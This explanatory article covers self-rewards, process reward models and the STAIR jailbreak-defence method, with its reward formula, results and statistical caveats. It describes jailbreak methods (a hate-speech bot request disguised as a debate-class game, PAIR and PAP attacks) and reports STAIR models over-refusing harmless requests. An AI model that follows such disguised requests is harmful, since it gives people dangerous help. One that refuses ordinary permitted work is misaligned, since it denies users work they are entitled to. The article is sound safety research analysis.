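# Self-rewarding in language models and the case for a trained process reward model

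## What are self-rewards and process reward models?

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent, but does little to make safe answers more likely than dangerous ones, or correct sums more likely than plausible but wrong ones. Developers therefore train the model further with a reward, a number that is higher for better answers. The model writes several answers, a judge of some kind scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions.

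Scores from people are expensive. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI model. Some tasks don't need human labels because a program can check the final number in a mathematics problem or run code against tests. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers need an existing reference answer. There is no reference answer for whether a reply about mixing household chemicals was responsible. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that once a model matches human experts in a specialised field, reliable labels become increasingly hard to get at any price.

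A self-reward does without the outside label. It is any score for an answer that comes from the same model that wrote the answer.

### Three kinds of self-reward

Suppose the policy attempts this problem five times: a jacket costs $80, and a shop takes 25% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. What is the final price? The first discount brings the price to $60 and the second takes off another $6, so the answer is $54. An easy mistake is to take the 10% off the original $80, which gives $52. The scores below are invented, but each column follows a method in real use.

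| Attempt | Answer | Written self-grade (out of 5) | Confidence reward | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $54 | 5 | −0.21 | 1 |
| B | $52 | 4 | −0.12 | 0 |
| C | $54 | 4 | −0.25 | 1 |
| D | $54 | 3 | −0.34 | 1 |
| E | $52 | 5 | −0.15 | 0 |

A **written self-grade** is a rating, in words or numbers, that a model gives its own answer when the developer prompts it to. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea of training on such grades its name. In that paper, the prompt tells the model to add up to five points one at a time, starting with a point for relevance and ending with one for expert quality, and to write a brief justification before giving the total. The totals varied between gradings, so the researchers had the model grade each answer three times and took the average.

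A **confidence reward** involves no question at all. Each time a model writes a token (a word or a piece of one), it first computes a probability for every token it could write next. A simple confidence reward takes the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer and averages their logarithms:

reward = (1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

A score of zero would mean complete certainty at every token, and more negative scores mean more hesitation. He and colleagues list five formulas of this kind. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a system trained with self-certainty as its only reward. All of the formulas rely on the assumption that a model is more certain when it is right.

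A **majority-vote reward** compares answers with one another. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, gives 1 to every attempt whose final answer matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. This assumes that correct attempts agree and incorrect ones differ from one another. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. It therefore suits mathematics but works poorly for most open-ended writing, because two sensible replies to a worried parent, for example, will rarely match word for word.

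In the table, only the vote separates the correct attempts from the incorrect ones. The written grades give attempts A and E the same score, and the confidence reward ranks attempt B first because a model can produce a familiar mistake with high confidence. If one more attempt had answered $52, the vote would have rewarded the mistake too.

Papers use the term "self-reward" loosely. For Yuan and colleagues it is a written grade, whereas for *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) it is the log-probability of the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats self-reward as one of three broad families of reward design, alongside rewards from trained models and from fixed rules. The broad sense is more useful because the different kinds of self-reward share the feature that matters, which is that the judge has the same knowledge, and probably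 many of the same blind spots, as the writer.

### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Reward accuracy is how often a self-reward agrees with the true label. For graded answers, researchers often measure it on pairs. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, counted how often their model ranked two responses in the same order as human raters. Precision is the share of the answers a judge accepts that are correct or safe, and it can be far lower than accuracy. For example, if 20 replies to dangerous requests are safe and 80 are unsafe, a judge that classifies 90% of each group correctly accepts 18 safe replies and 8 unsafe ones. Its accuracy is 90%, but its precision is 18 out of 26, or about 69%.

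The distribution of errors also matters. Noise varies from one judgement to the next, so it averages out over many judgements, but systematic error leans the same way each time and remains after averaging. In the jacket problem, if the policy reaches the correct answer of $54 on 60% of its attempts and $52 on the other 40%, noise will still produce a majority for $52 in about 32% of sets of five attempts. With 101 attempts, the figure falls to about 2%. If the policy instead makes the tempting mistake on 60% of its attempts, the error is systematic, and more attempts make a majority for $52 more likely.

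Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also divide the error of majority votes into noise and systematic error. They conclude that the systematic part is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and their own remedy addresses only the noise. Averaging three written grades has the same limit, since a model that overrates a certain kind of bad answer will overrate it in all three. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while labels from AI models have low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, but it explains why cheap AI labels can look clean and a model can still learn something wrong from them.

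### Outcome and process reward models

The alternative to asking the policy is to train a separate judge. A reward model is usually a language model that engineers have altered to put out a score, and then trained on examples of good and bad answers. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer. A process reward model, or PRM, scores a partial solution after each reasoning step. Here is one of the failed attempts at the jacket problem, written out:

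1. 25% of $80 is $20.
2. The price after the first discount is $80 − $20 = $60.
3. The second discount is 10% of $80, which is $8.
4. The final price is $60 − $8 = $52.

A good outcome reward model might give a four-step solution a score of 0.1, meaning a 10% chance that the answer is right. A good process reward model might give the steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.40. The low third score shows where the solution went wrong, and it is available before the policy writes step 4. Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Some systems multiply them, which gives about 0.02 here, while others take the lowest score or the last one.

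*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, made the approach prominent. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found that process and outcome supervision did about equally well on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and far more labels, with people marking some 800,000 individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. They then tested each reward model on fresh exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics by having it pick the best of 100 solutions from a fixed policy. The process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap may not be due only to the kind of supervision, but a smaller experiment with matched data also found that process supervision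 did better.

Part of the explanation is that final answers can be misleading labels. A solution to the jacket problem might wrongly take $8 off $60, then make a subtraction error and arrive at the correct answer of $54. An outcome reward model trained on final answers counts that solution as a success, while a person marking each step would not.

Marking 800,000 steps by hand is beyond most research groups, and the labels may not transfer well between models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that a process reward model trained on the OpenAI labels was easy to fool when it judged solutions from a different policy. The paper instead used Monte Carlo estimates, which need no hand marking. A program has the policy finish a partial solution many times and records the share of endings that reach the right answer. If nine endings in ten succeed after step 2 of the jacket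 problem and one in ten after step 3, the labels are 0.9 and 0.1. These labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is sound, and Liu and colleagues warn that a logically correct step need not raise that chance. The method also requires a known right answer, unless the policy itself judges the endings, in which case the process reward model learns from self-rewards.

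Often the available labels are comparisons. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt with a mark on the better one. To learn from such pairs, a reward model r commonly minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired contests:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so the formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the better response wins. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the better response leads by two points, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by two, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most on the pairs that it ranks in the wrong order. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability or the loss, so a score of 3 has meaning only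 relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

### Training the policy and choosing among its answers

A reward has two uses, whether it comes from the policy itself or from a separate model. The first is to train the policy, which changes its weights and so affects all its later answers.

One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), from a 2023 paper of that name, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss again, but replaces r with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's current probability and its probability when training began. Training lowers the loss by making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, both probabilities can fall, and Lambert notes that in practice they often do, with the worse response's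 falling more.

The pairs for DPO can come from self-rewards, which are scores a model gives its own responses. Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and grade them, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They trained the model on these pairs and repeated the process with the new model. Over successive models, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off with further rounds.

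Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can supply preference pairs of single steps. It builds a tree of partial solutions by repeating the same procedure many times. Each time, the search picks a promising branch, the policy adds a step and continues to a finished answer, and the reward for that answer counts towards every step that led to it. A step's value is the average reward of the answers reached through it. In the jacket problem, one branch would take 10% of $60 and another would take 10% of $80. If the reward is reasonably accurate, these two steps will have very different values and can be used as a preference pair.

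The second use is test-time selection, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The policy produces several answers or partial answers, and the reward determines which to keep. Best-of-N is the simplest form: sample N complete answers and return the one with the highest score. Beam search selects among partial answers instead. In a typical set-up, the policy writes 16 versions of the first step, a process reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best four. The policy then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

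Beam search can avoid a lot of wasted writing, but it may discard the beginning of the best solution. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* that later accuracy can't recover a solution lost this way. Beam search also limits the choice of judge. A majority vote can't judge half-finished solutions because they have no final answers to count. A confidence reward can score them. A written self-grade can too, but it requires the model to write a judgement for every candidate at every step. A process reward model of the kind Lightman and colleagues trained scores all the steps of a solution in a single pass.

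A judge's errors also show up in different places in the two uses. During training, the judge evaluates thousands of examples, and the finished policy runs without it. During selection, the judge runs every time, and its judgement of a few answers determines which one the user reads. In *STAIR* (2025), a safety training method, the policy trains on its own judgements, and a process reward model trained on those same judgements chooses among the answers.

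## How does STAIR use a model's own judgements to train it for safety?

STAIR is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse straight away, and such refusals often depend on how a request looks. In an example from *STAIR*, a model trained with ordinary DPO refuses a blunt request for a bot that automates hate speech on social media. The attacker then presents the bot as part of a game for a debate class and requires the reply to start with "Sure, I'm happy to help", and the same model explains how to build it.

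*STAIR* is meant to teach a model to think through a request before answering, and to use its own judgements to learn which lines of thought lead to safe answers. The paper, mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2025. Its two test models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, came out in 2024 and were small even then. They write and judge poorly by the standards of late 2026.

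### Borrowed reasoning, then a search

The first stage uses answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model, rather than self-reward. GPT-4o writes step-by-step answers to about 20,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests from a safety dataset and half general requests. Each step is a titled block, and the last block holds the final answer. The researchers instruct GPT-4o to analyse the problem first, consider any risks that appear along the way, and refuse clearly if the request is unsafe. They then discard answers with broken formatting and unsafe answers to the safety prompts.

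In a sample on *STAIR*'s code page, the user asks how to make a poison to kill a boss. The first step identifies the intent to harm someone, the second considers the law and the ethics, and the final block is a refusal that suggests seeking professional help. The small model learns to imitate thousands of such examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model then writes the steps and judges the final answers in a Monte Carlo tree search, which makes 200 passes through the tree for each prompt. The search favours steps with a high average reward but gives a bonus to steps it has rarely tried. When it returns to a step with no continuations yet, the model writes four possible next steps and the program picks one at random. Once the model reaches a final answer, it rates that answer for helpfulness and safety, and a formula combines the two ratings into one reward.

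The model rates only final answers, and a step's value comes from the ratings of the answers reached through it. In the debate-class example, one opening step might treat the request as a programming exercise, while another might point out that automated provocation could spread hate speech. The first step gets a low value if it mostly leads to working instructions for the bot, and the second gets a higher value if it mostly leads to refusals.

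Two next steps that continue the same partial solution become a preference pair if the gap between their values exceeds one threshold and the higher value exceeds another. This discards pairs with similar values and pairs in which both steps are bad. The researchers adjusted the thresholds to get the amount of data they wanted, but the paper does not list them.

The model then trains on these pairs with DPO, and the whole procedure runs three times. After each round, the newly trained model writes and judges the responses for the next one. Each round uses 5,000 safety prompts and 5,000 helpfulness prompts. The second round also includes 1,000 jailbreak prompts, and the third includes 2,000. After the last round, the researchers train STAIR's process reward model on the search trees.

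A tree takes about 15 seconds to build but yields many pairs, so each usable pair takes about 0.47 seconds. That is only slightly more than the roughly 0.40 seconds per pair for plain self-rewarding, which compares whole responses. Training from start to finish took 30 hours on eight A800 graphics processors.

### A reward that puts safety first

The model rates each final answer once for helpfulness and once for safety. STAIR rescales the helpfulness rating, which runs from 1 to 5, to a number H between −1 and 1, so a rating of 3 becomes 0. The safety score S is 1 if the model judges the answer safe and −1 if it judges it unsafe.

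Simply adding the two numbers would not work. A refusal of a harmful request is safe but gives the user nothing, so it would score 1 − 1 = 0. Detailed instructions for the same request would score −1 + 1 = 0, and the search would have no reason to prefer the refusal. *STAIR* therefore requires the reward to have three properties:

- Any safe answer scores higher than any unsafe one.
- Greater helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of an unsafe one, because better instructions for causing harm are worse.
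- There is a fixed level of safety at which differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness, and a fixed level of helpfulness at which they equal differences in safety.

The third property keeps the search useful for ordinary requests. If every answer to a cooking question is safe, the search should look for the most helpful one.

Under mild mathematical assumptions, the paper proves that the second and third properties hold only for rewards of the form

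R = F(S) × H + S − C × F(S) + c

where F is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones, and C and c are constants. (F must also equal 1 at the fixed level of safety in the third property.) The simplest choice that satisfies the first property too is F(S) = S, with C = −1 and c = 0. This gives the reward that STAIR uses:

R = 2S + S × H

The four extreme cases are:

| Final answer | S | H | Reward |
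|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and fully helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe refusal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe but useless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and detailed | −1 | 1 | −3 |

For safe answers, the formula reduces to 2 + H, so their scores differ only by helpfulness. If H is fixed at −1, it reduces to S. Doubling S keeps safe and unsafe answers apart, because with S + S × H, a refusal and a useless unsafe answer would both score 0.

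Suppose the search reaches four answers through each of the two opening steps in the debate-class example. The programming-exercise step leads to three detailed sets of instructions and one refusal, with rewards of −3, −3, −3 and 1, so its value is −2. The step that mentions the danger of hate speech leads to four refusals, so its value is 1. The gap is 3, and the pair would probably pass the thresholds.

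The exact formula seems to matter less than the ordering. *STAIR* tested several other versions of the formula, each with one round of training on 2,000 prompts. The fine-tuned Llama model started with a goodness score of 0.6536 on the StrongReject jailbreak benchmark, where 1 would mean no harmful help at all. The versions scored between 0.6633 and 0.6753 after training, and the paper calls the differences insignificant.

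*PRISM* (2025), a later tree-search method for models that handle images, uses GPT-4o to score the safety of each step directly and passes only the helpfulness reward back up the tree. It can therefore penalise dangerous reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal. In STAIR, by contrast, a step that spells out harmful details and then leads to a refusal still earns 1, because the judge's input doesn't include the step.

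### What one wrong safety verdict does

If the model mistakes an unsafe answer for a safe one, the reward rises by 4 + 2H, from −2 − H to 2 + H. The rise is 2 for a useless answer and 6 for a detailed one, so the most dangerous mistakes distort the reward most. If the model judges a full set of instructions for the hate-speech bot to be safe, their reward rises from −3 to 3, the highest available, while a correct refusal gets 1.

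Averaging over many answers gives some protection against the model's misjudgements. Suppose one step always leads to detailed harmful answers, and a rival step always leads to refusals, which the model correctly judges safe. If the model wrongly judges a share p of the harmful answers safe, the first step has an expected value of −3 + 6p, and the second has a value of 1. The harmful step scores higher only if p is above two thirds. If the model makes this mistake at random 20% of the time, the harmful step has a value of about −1.8, well below 1.

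If the error is systematic, however, and a certain disguise fools the judge nine times in ten, the harmful step has a value of 2.4 and DPO will teach the model to take it. This is a real possibility, because the judge reads the same disguised prompt as the writer, although it has the advantage of also reading the answer. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, built their own jailbreak defence on the idea that harmful intent is easier to recognise in an attempted answer than in the request. Their model drafts a summary of its answer and checks it against safety policies before replying.

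The opposite mistake, flagging safe answers as unsafe, does damage at a lower error rate. Suppose the user asks something harmless, and one step leads to full, helpful answers while another leads to refusals. The refusals are useless but safe, so they earn a reward of 1. If the model wrongly flags a share q of the helpful answers as unsafe, their average reward is 3 − 6q, which drops below 1 once q exceeds one third. In these simplified cases, then, the error rate needed to teach a needless refusal is half that needed to teach a harmful answer. A designer who fears harmful answers more than needless refusals might want this asymmetry, but it makes over-refusal the more likely result of a poor judge.

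### The safety prompt and the word "sorry"

The safety prompt shows the model a question and an answer. If the question has harmful intent, the answer must "directly refuse to answer this question", and any other answer counts as unsafe. If the question has no harmful intent, the answer must be ethical and must not give dangerous information. The model must therefore judge both what the user wants and whether the answer suits it, but it gives only one verdict. Jailbreaks attack the first of these judgements. The prompt also does not allow a partial answer, such as general safety information in response to a dangerous question.

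An appendix to *STAIR* reports that the researchers sometimes noticed refusals of clearly risky questions and used a rule "to get more accurate rewarding". The rule looks for the word "sorry" and takes the length of the response into account. They used it even though judging these answers should be easy once the model has recognised a harmful request, since it only has to see whether the answer is a refusal.

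Scoring refusals by rule is not unusual. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a much more elaborate system, which has been part of OpenAI's safety work since the launch of GPT-4. The system breaks good behaviour into simple statements about a response, such as that it is judgmental or contains disallowed content, and builds its rules from these.

STAIR presents this stage as needing no external signals beyond the prompts, but the rule relies on a keyword written by a person, which is a crude external signal. The rule also suggests that the model's own ratings were unreliable in the easiest cases, where the risk was plain and the answer was a refusal. They are unlikely to be more reliable on disguised requests. STAIR suggests that the ratings are more reliable because the model reasons before giving them, but it reports no accuracy figure for the ratings,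 no count of how often the rule changed a reward, and no training run without the rule. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain in safety comes from the model's own judgements and how much from keyword matching.

The rule can make systematic errors of its own. The instructions for GPT-4o recommend varied refusals, including "Unfortunately, I am unable to fulfill this request" and "I must decline", neither of which contains the keyword. A reply can also apologise and then help, which may be why the rule also uses length.

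Some later safety methods keep the self-written reasoning but use a separate model to judge the results. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two newer 14-billion-parameter models reason about written safety rules, used a safety classifier called WildGuard to select examples, and trained the models on those examples. After two rounds, the average share of harmless responses across six jailbreak benchmarks rose from about 21% to about 94% for both models, as measured by a different classifier. Cao and colleagues likewise used Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, as the safety reward in the reinforcement learning version of their method. Neither paper tested the model's own verdicts for comparison, so these choices suggest what researchers trust but don't show that self-judgement fails.

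### How much of the improvement came from self-reward?

The main test in *STAIR* is the average goodness score under two StrongReject attacks, PAIR and PAP. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the request until it gets through. PAP uses persuasion, in this case by misrepresenting the purpose of the request. The table also includes plain self-rewarding, the method of Yuan and colleagues, which the researchers ran for three rounds as a comparison.

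| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4054 | 0.3808 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 0.4633 | 0.5062 |
| STAIR, after GPT-4o's examples only | 0.6536 | 0.7356 |
| STAIR, after round 1 | 0.6955 | 0.7606 |
| STAIR, after round 2 | 0.7973 | 0.8137 |
| STAIR, after round 3 | 0.8798 | 0.8486 |

STAIR is far ahead of plain self-rewarding on both models, but much of its lead existed before it used any self-rewards. GPT-4o's examples account for 52% of STAIR's total gain on Llama and 76% on Qwen. The three self-rewarded rounds added 0.226 on Llama and 0.113 on Qwen. Plain self-rewarding, which started from the original models, added only 0.058 on Llama but 0.125 on Qwen, slightly more than STAIR's three rounds.

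That comparison is a little unfair to STAIR, because a model that is already fairly safe has less room to improve. STAIR's rounds removed 65% of the remaining harmfulness on Llama and 43% on Qwen, while plain self-rewarding removed 10% and 20%. The rounds clearly helped, but a fair test would have started plain self-rewarding from the model that had already learned from GPT-4o, which the paper did not do.

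A smaller experiment on Llama compares training on complete responses with training on steps. The researchers started from the fine-tuned model, which scored 0.6536, and trained it for one round on self-rewarded pairs of complete responses from the search trees. This raised the score to 0.6663. Training on the same number of step pairs instead raised it to 0.6955. The result supports the use of steps, but it comes from one round on one model, and the paper gives no margins of error.

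Repeating the search with an improved model also appears to help. Using all the prompts in a single round gave 0.7342, compared with 0.8798 after three rounds. The improvement from round to round is harder to interpret, because jailbreak prompts were used only in the second and third rounds, which also had the largest gains on both models.

Two other comparisons suggest that learned reasoning matters more than where the labels come from. DPO on all 50,000 labelled pairs, without reasoning, scored 0.5054 on Llama and 0.5026 on Qwen. Plain self-rewarding used none of those labels, yet it came fairly close to DPO on Llama and matched it on Qwen. Prompting the original models to reason step by step did not help, with both scoring about 0.379. On Llama, however, the reasoning examples alone were not enough to beat SACPO, a two-stage form of DPO designed to balance safety with helpfulness, which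 scored 0.7264. STAIR overtook it only in the second self-rewarded round.

Both models mostly kept their general ability after training. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow everyday instructions, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 25.55% to 38.66%, and Qwen's rose from 20.06% to 26.31%. On grade-school mathematics, Llama's score rose by two points, while Qwen's fell by almost two.

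GPT-4o wrote STAIR's reasoning examples and also graded the StrongReject answers, so the grades might favour its own style of refusal. Cao and colleagues provide a check. They tested the finished Llama model on StrongReject prompts, with no attack and under seven kinds of attack, and scored the answers with three other judges:

| Judge | Original Llama | STAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.50 | 0.82 |
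| StrongReject's own trained evaluator | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The gain is large whichever judge scores it, but the level of safety is less certain. On the same set of PAIR attacks, STAIR scored 0.42 according to Llama Guard and 0.88 according to the HarmBench classifier.

The protection also extends to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran seven such attacks, which succeeded 31.4% of the time on average against STAIR, compared with 74.9% against the original Llama model. STAIR did better than every other existing defence in the test, but the attacks' success rate against it ranged from 10% for two of them to 69% for another.

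### The cost in harmless requests

*STAIR* reports that its final models refuse 99% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. The benchmark also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The researchers left these out, so the 99% figure doesn't measure needless refusals.

Other groups have since run the harmless half of XSTest. Cao and colleagues found that STAIR's Llama model accepted 64.0% of the requests, down from 93.6% for the original model. Miah and colleagues found that full compliance fell from 92.8% to 62.0% on XSTest, and from 93.2% to 44.1% on a larger collection of 2,077 harmless prompts. Both groups were promoting rival methods, but their similar results on XSTest make the finding hard to dismiss.

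In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different test. They gave models detailed rules for five settings, including children's stories and travel planning. Some rules covered safety, and others covered what a good answer should contain. The original Llama model broke no safety rule in 56.87% of its responses, compared with 89.27% for STAIR. But the average share of content rules followed in each response fell from 65.99% to 36.86%, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to frequent refusals. In a talk about *STAIR*, Yinpeng Dong, one of its researchers, acknowledged over-refusal in RealSafe-R1, a later series of models made by applying the framework to DeepSeek-R1.

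The reward formula may be part of the cause, since relatively few false alarms are enough to make it favour a refusal, and the training data may be another part. GPT-4o filtered the main safety dataset to keep only truly harmful prompts, and the helpfulness prompts came from a general collection. The paper doesn't mention deliberately adding harmless questions that sound dangerous, which would teach a model to tell the difference. Miah and colleagues included 600 sensitive but harmless conversations when they trained the same Llama model, and its average compliance on the two sets of harmless prompts was 93.3%. Their method differs from STAIR in many other ways, including its use of labels from a stronger model, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

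STAIR's model also seems to reason less before it refuses. Under attack, Miah and colleagues measured an average of 224 tokens of reasoning before a refusal and 825 before an answer, and they suspect that the model often commits to refusing too early. *STAIR*'s own figures partly fit this. Over the three self-rewarded rounds, the average response to a StrongReject prompt shrank from 524 tokens to 320, while responses to everyday instructions grew slightly longer. Some of that drop is because refusals are shorter than harmful answers. No outside test covers the model after training on GPT-4o's examples but before self-reward, so it isn't clear whether imitation or self-reward caused the needless refusals. The STAIR researchers have released that earlier model, and running the harmless half of XSTest on it would do much to settle the question.

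## Why did STAIR train a process reward model to choose answers, and how much did it gain?

After three rounds of DPO, a STAIR model can answer requests on its own. Developers willing to spend more computing time on each request can add the process reward model, which chooses among several answers or partial answers.

The policy could choose answers itself, because the two rating prompts from the search would also work on a live request. To justify training a separate process reward model, *STAIR* offers an argument and a small experiment.

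### Turning the search trees into a judge

The process reward model starts as a copy of the final Llama policy. The researchers replaced its last layer, which computes the probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single score for a request and a partial solution. They then trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss, making one pass through 70,000 pairs from the search trees of all three rounds. They did not test a process reward model for Qwen.

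The requirements for these pairs are looser than for the DPO pairs, which contain two next steps that continue the same partial solution. Here the two partial solutions only have to respond to the same request and have the same number of steps. They may differ from the first step onward, as solutions compared in beam search often do. STAIR also dropped the rule that the better member of a pair must be good in itself, and required only a clear gap in value between the two. It added pairs of complete answers as well, because best-of-N compares finished answers that can have different numbers of steps.

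In the debate-class example, suppose one branch of the tree spends two steps planning the code and has a value of −2, while another spends two steps on the risk of spreading hate speech and has a value of 1. These two branches form a training pair. The loss uses only their order, so a pair with a gap of 3 gets the same label as a pair that barely passes the threshold. The resulting scores rank partial solutions but may not match the average rewards in the tree.

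In his talk about *STAIR*, Dong described training "precise reward models" for each step. The paper doesn't report how often the reward model ranks new pairs correctly, so the only evidence of its precision is the quality of the answers it selects.

### The case against self-reward at test time

The *STAIR* preprint of February 2025 hardly discusses the choice of judge. It notes that selection usually needs a reward model and that the search trees already contain the data to train one. The version published at ICML adds a passage, headed "Beyond Self-Rewarding", on the question of why the researchers didn't simply use self-reward.

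STAIR argues that a self-reward at test time covers only the finished answer and can be noisy on any one sample, while the process reward model learns from step values that average many ratings. It argues that this makes the process reward model more efficient and more reliable across different kinds of answers. STAIR also reports that selecting answers by self-reward led to higher variance in helpfulness.

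The point about noise is plausible, and the reward formula probably makes it worse. With two possible safety verdicts and five helpfulness ratings, the self-reward can take only ten values. Four decent answers to an ordinary question may easily get the same score, which leaves the choice to chance. A process reward model outputs a continuous score, so it will rarely produce a tie. A simpler remedy for noise, though, is to grade each answer several times and take the average, as Yuan and colleagues did when they built their training pairs. *STAIR* doesn't report trying this at test time.

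STAIR's rating prompts limit its self-reward to finished answers, but self-reward in general does not have this limit. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a model that judges its own reasoning one step at a time. The model is prompted to compare two steps instead of scoring each one, because comparisons gave steadier judgements.

Efficiency may be the best argument for the process reward model. The policy has to write two judgements, with reasoning, for each answer it grades, so choosing among four answers takes eight written judgements. The process reward model reads each answer once and writes nothing, but it is a second model with about eight billion parameters that has to be held in memory alongside the policy. *STAIR* gives no timings for selection by self-reward, so the size of the saving is unknown.

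### The best-of-4 comparison

The experiment used two early versions of the Llama model, one trained only on GPT-4o's examples and one after a single round of DPO. Each version wrote four answers per prompt, and STAIR picked one using either the model's own rating or the process reward model.

| Model | Selection | Goodness score (StrongReject) | Win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | 0.6536 | 30.02% |
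| Fine-tuned | Self-reward, best of 4 | 0.6719 | 30.57% |
| Fine-tuned | Process reward model, best of 4 | 0.6727 | 30.95% |
| After DPO round 1 | None | 0.6955 | 32.86% |
| After DPO round 1 | Self-reward, best of 4 | 0.7370 | 32.03% |
| After DPO round 1 | Process reward model, best of 4 | 0.7384 | 33.11% |
| After DPO round 3 | None | 0.8798 | 35.96% |

The AlpacaEval figures can be compared only with each other. The paper's main results give different win rates for the same three models without selection (31.21%, 34.48% and 38.66%), although the goodness scores are identical in both places. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two sets of figures may use different kinds of AlpacaEval win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes two kinds, the raw share of comparisons won and a rate that corrects for the tendency of AI judges to prefer longer answers.

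On safety, the two judges did almost equally well. Self-reward raised the goodness score by 0.0183 for the fine-tuned model and by 0.0415 for the model after one round of DPO, while the process reward model raised it by 0.0191 and 0.0429. Self-reward therefore achieved about 96% of the process reward model's gain without any extra training.

On AlpacaEval the process reward model has a larger lead, of 0.38 and 1.08 points. The result that looks worst for self-reward is the drop from 32.86% without selection to 32.03% with the best of four answers, but the two scores also used different decoding methods. The unselected answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. For test-time selection, the researchers had the model choose tokens partly at random so that the four answers would differ. Random choices can lower the average quality of the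 answers, so even a good judge might only make up for that loss. Picking one of the four answers at random would have separated the effect of sampling from the effect of selection, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

The table also contains averages only. It can't show whether helpfulness varied more under self-reward, which is what the passage says happened.

### Are the differences larger than chance?

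*STAIR* gives no margins of error for these scores, but we can estimate how much a single answer affects them. StrongReject contains 313 forbidden requests, according to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). If the researchers used all of them under both attacks, each goodness score is an average over 626 answers. The benchmark scores a refusal 0 for harmfulness and any other answer between 0 and 1, depending on how specific and convincing it is. One answer changing from a refusal to full, detailed compliance would therefore move the average by 0.0016, which is more than either gap between the judges.

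Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and arrived at a rule of thumb for the standard error of the gap between two models that answer the same questions:

standard error ≈ √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Here p is the average score and N is the number of questions. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error before it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the goodness scores in the table, the rule gives a standard error of 0.018 to 0.019, more than ten times either gap. Convincingly detecting a true difference of 0.0014 would take nearly 400,000 answers. AlpacaEval's default set of 805 prompts gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so leads of 0.38 and 1.08 points could easily be due to chance as well.

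These figures are rough. The rule works best for questions with right or wrong answers, and partial scores tend to vary less, which makes the error smaller. The error also shrinks if both judges chose from the same sets of four answers, because they would often have picked the same one. But each forbidden request appears twice, once under each attack, and the two results are not independent, which increases the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for related questions like these, and recommends that developers publish the standard error of the gap whenever they compare two models.

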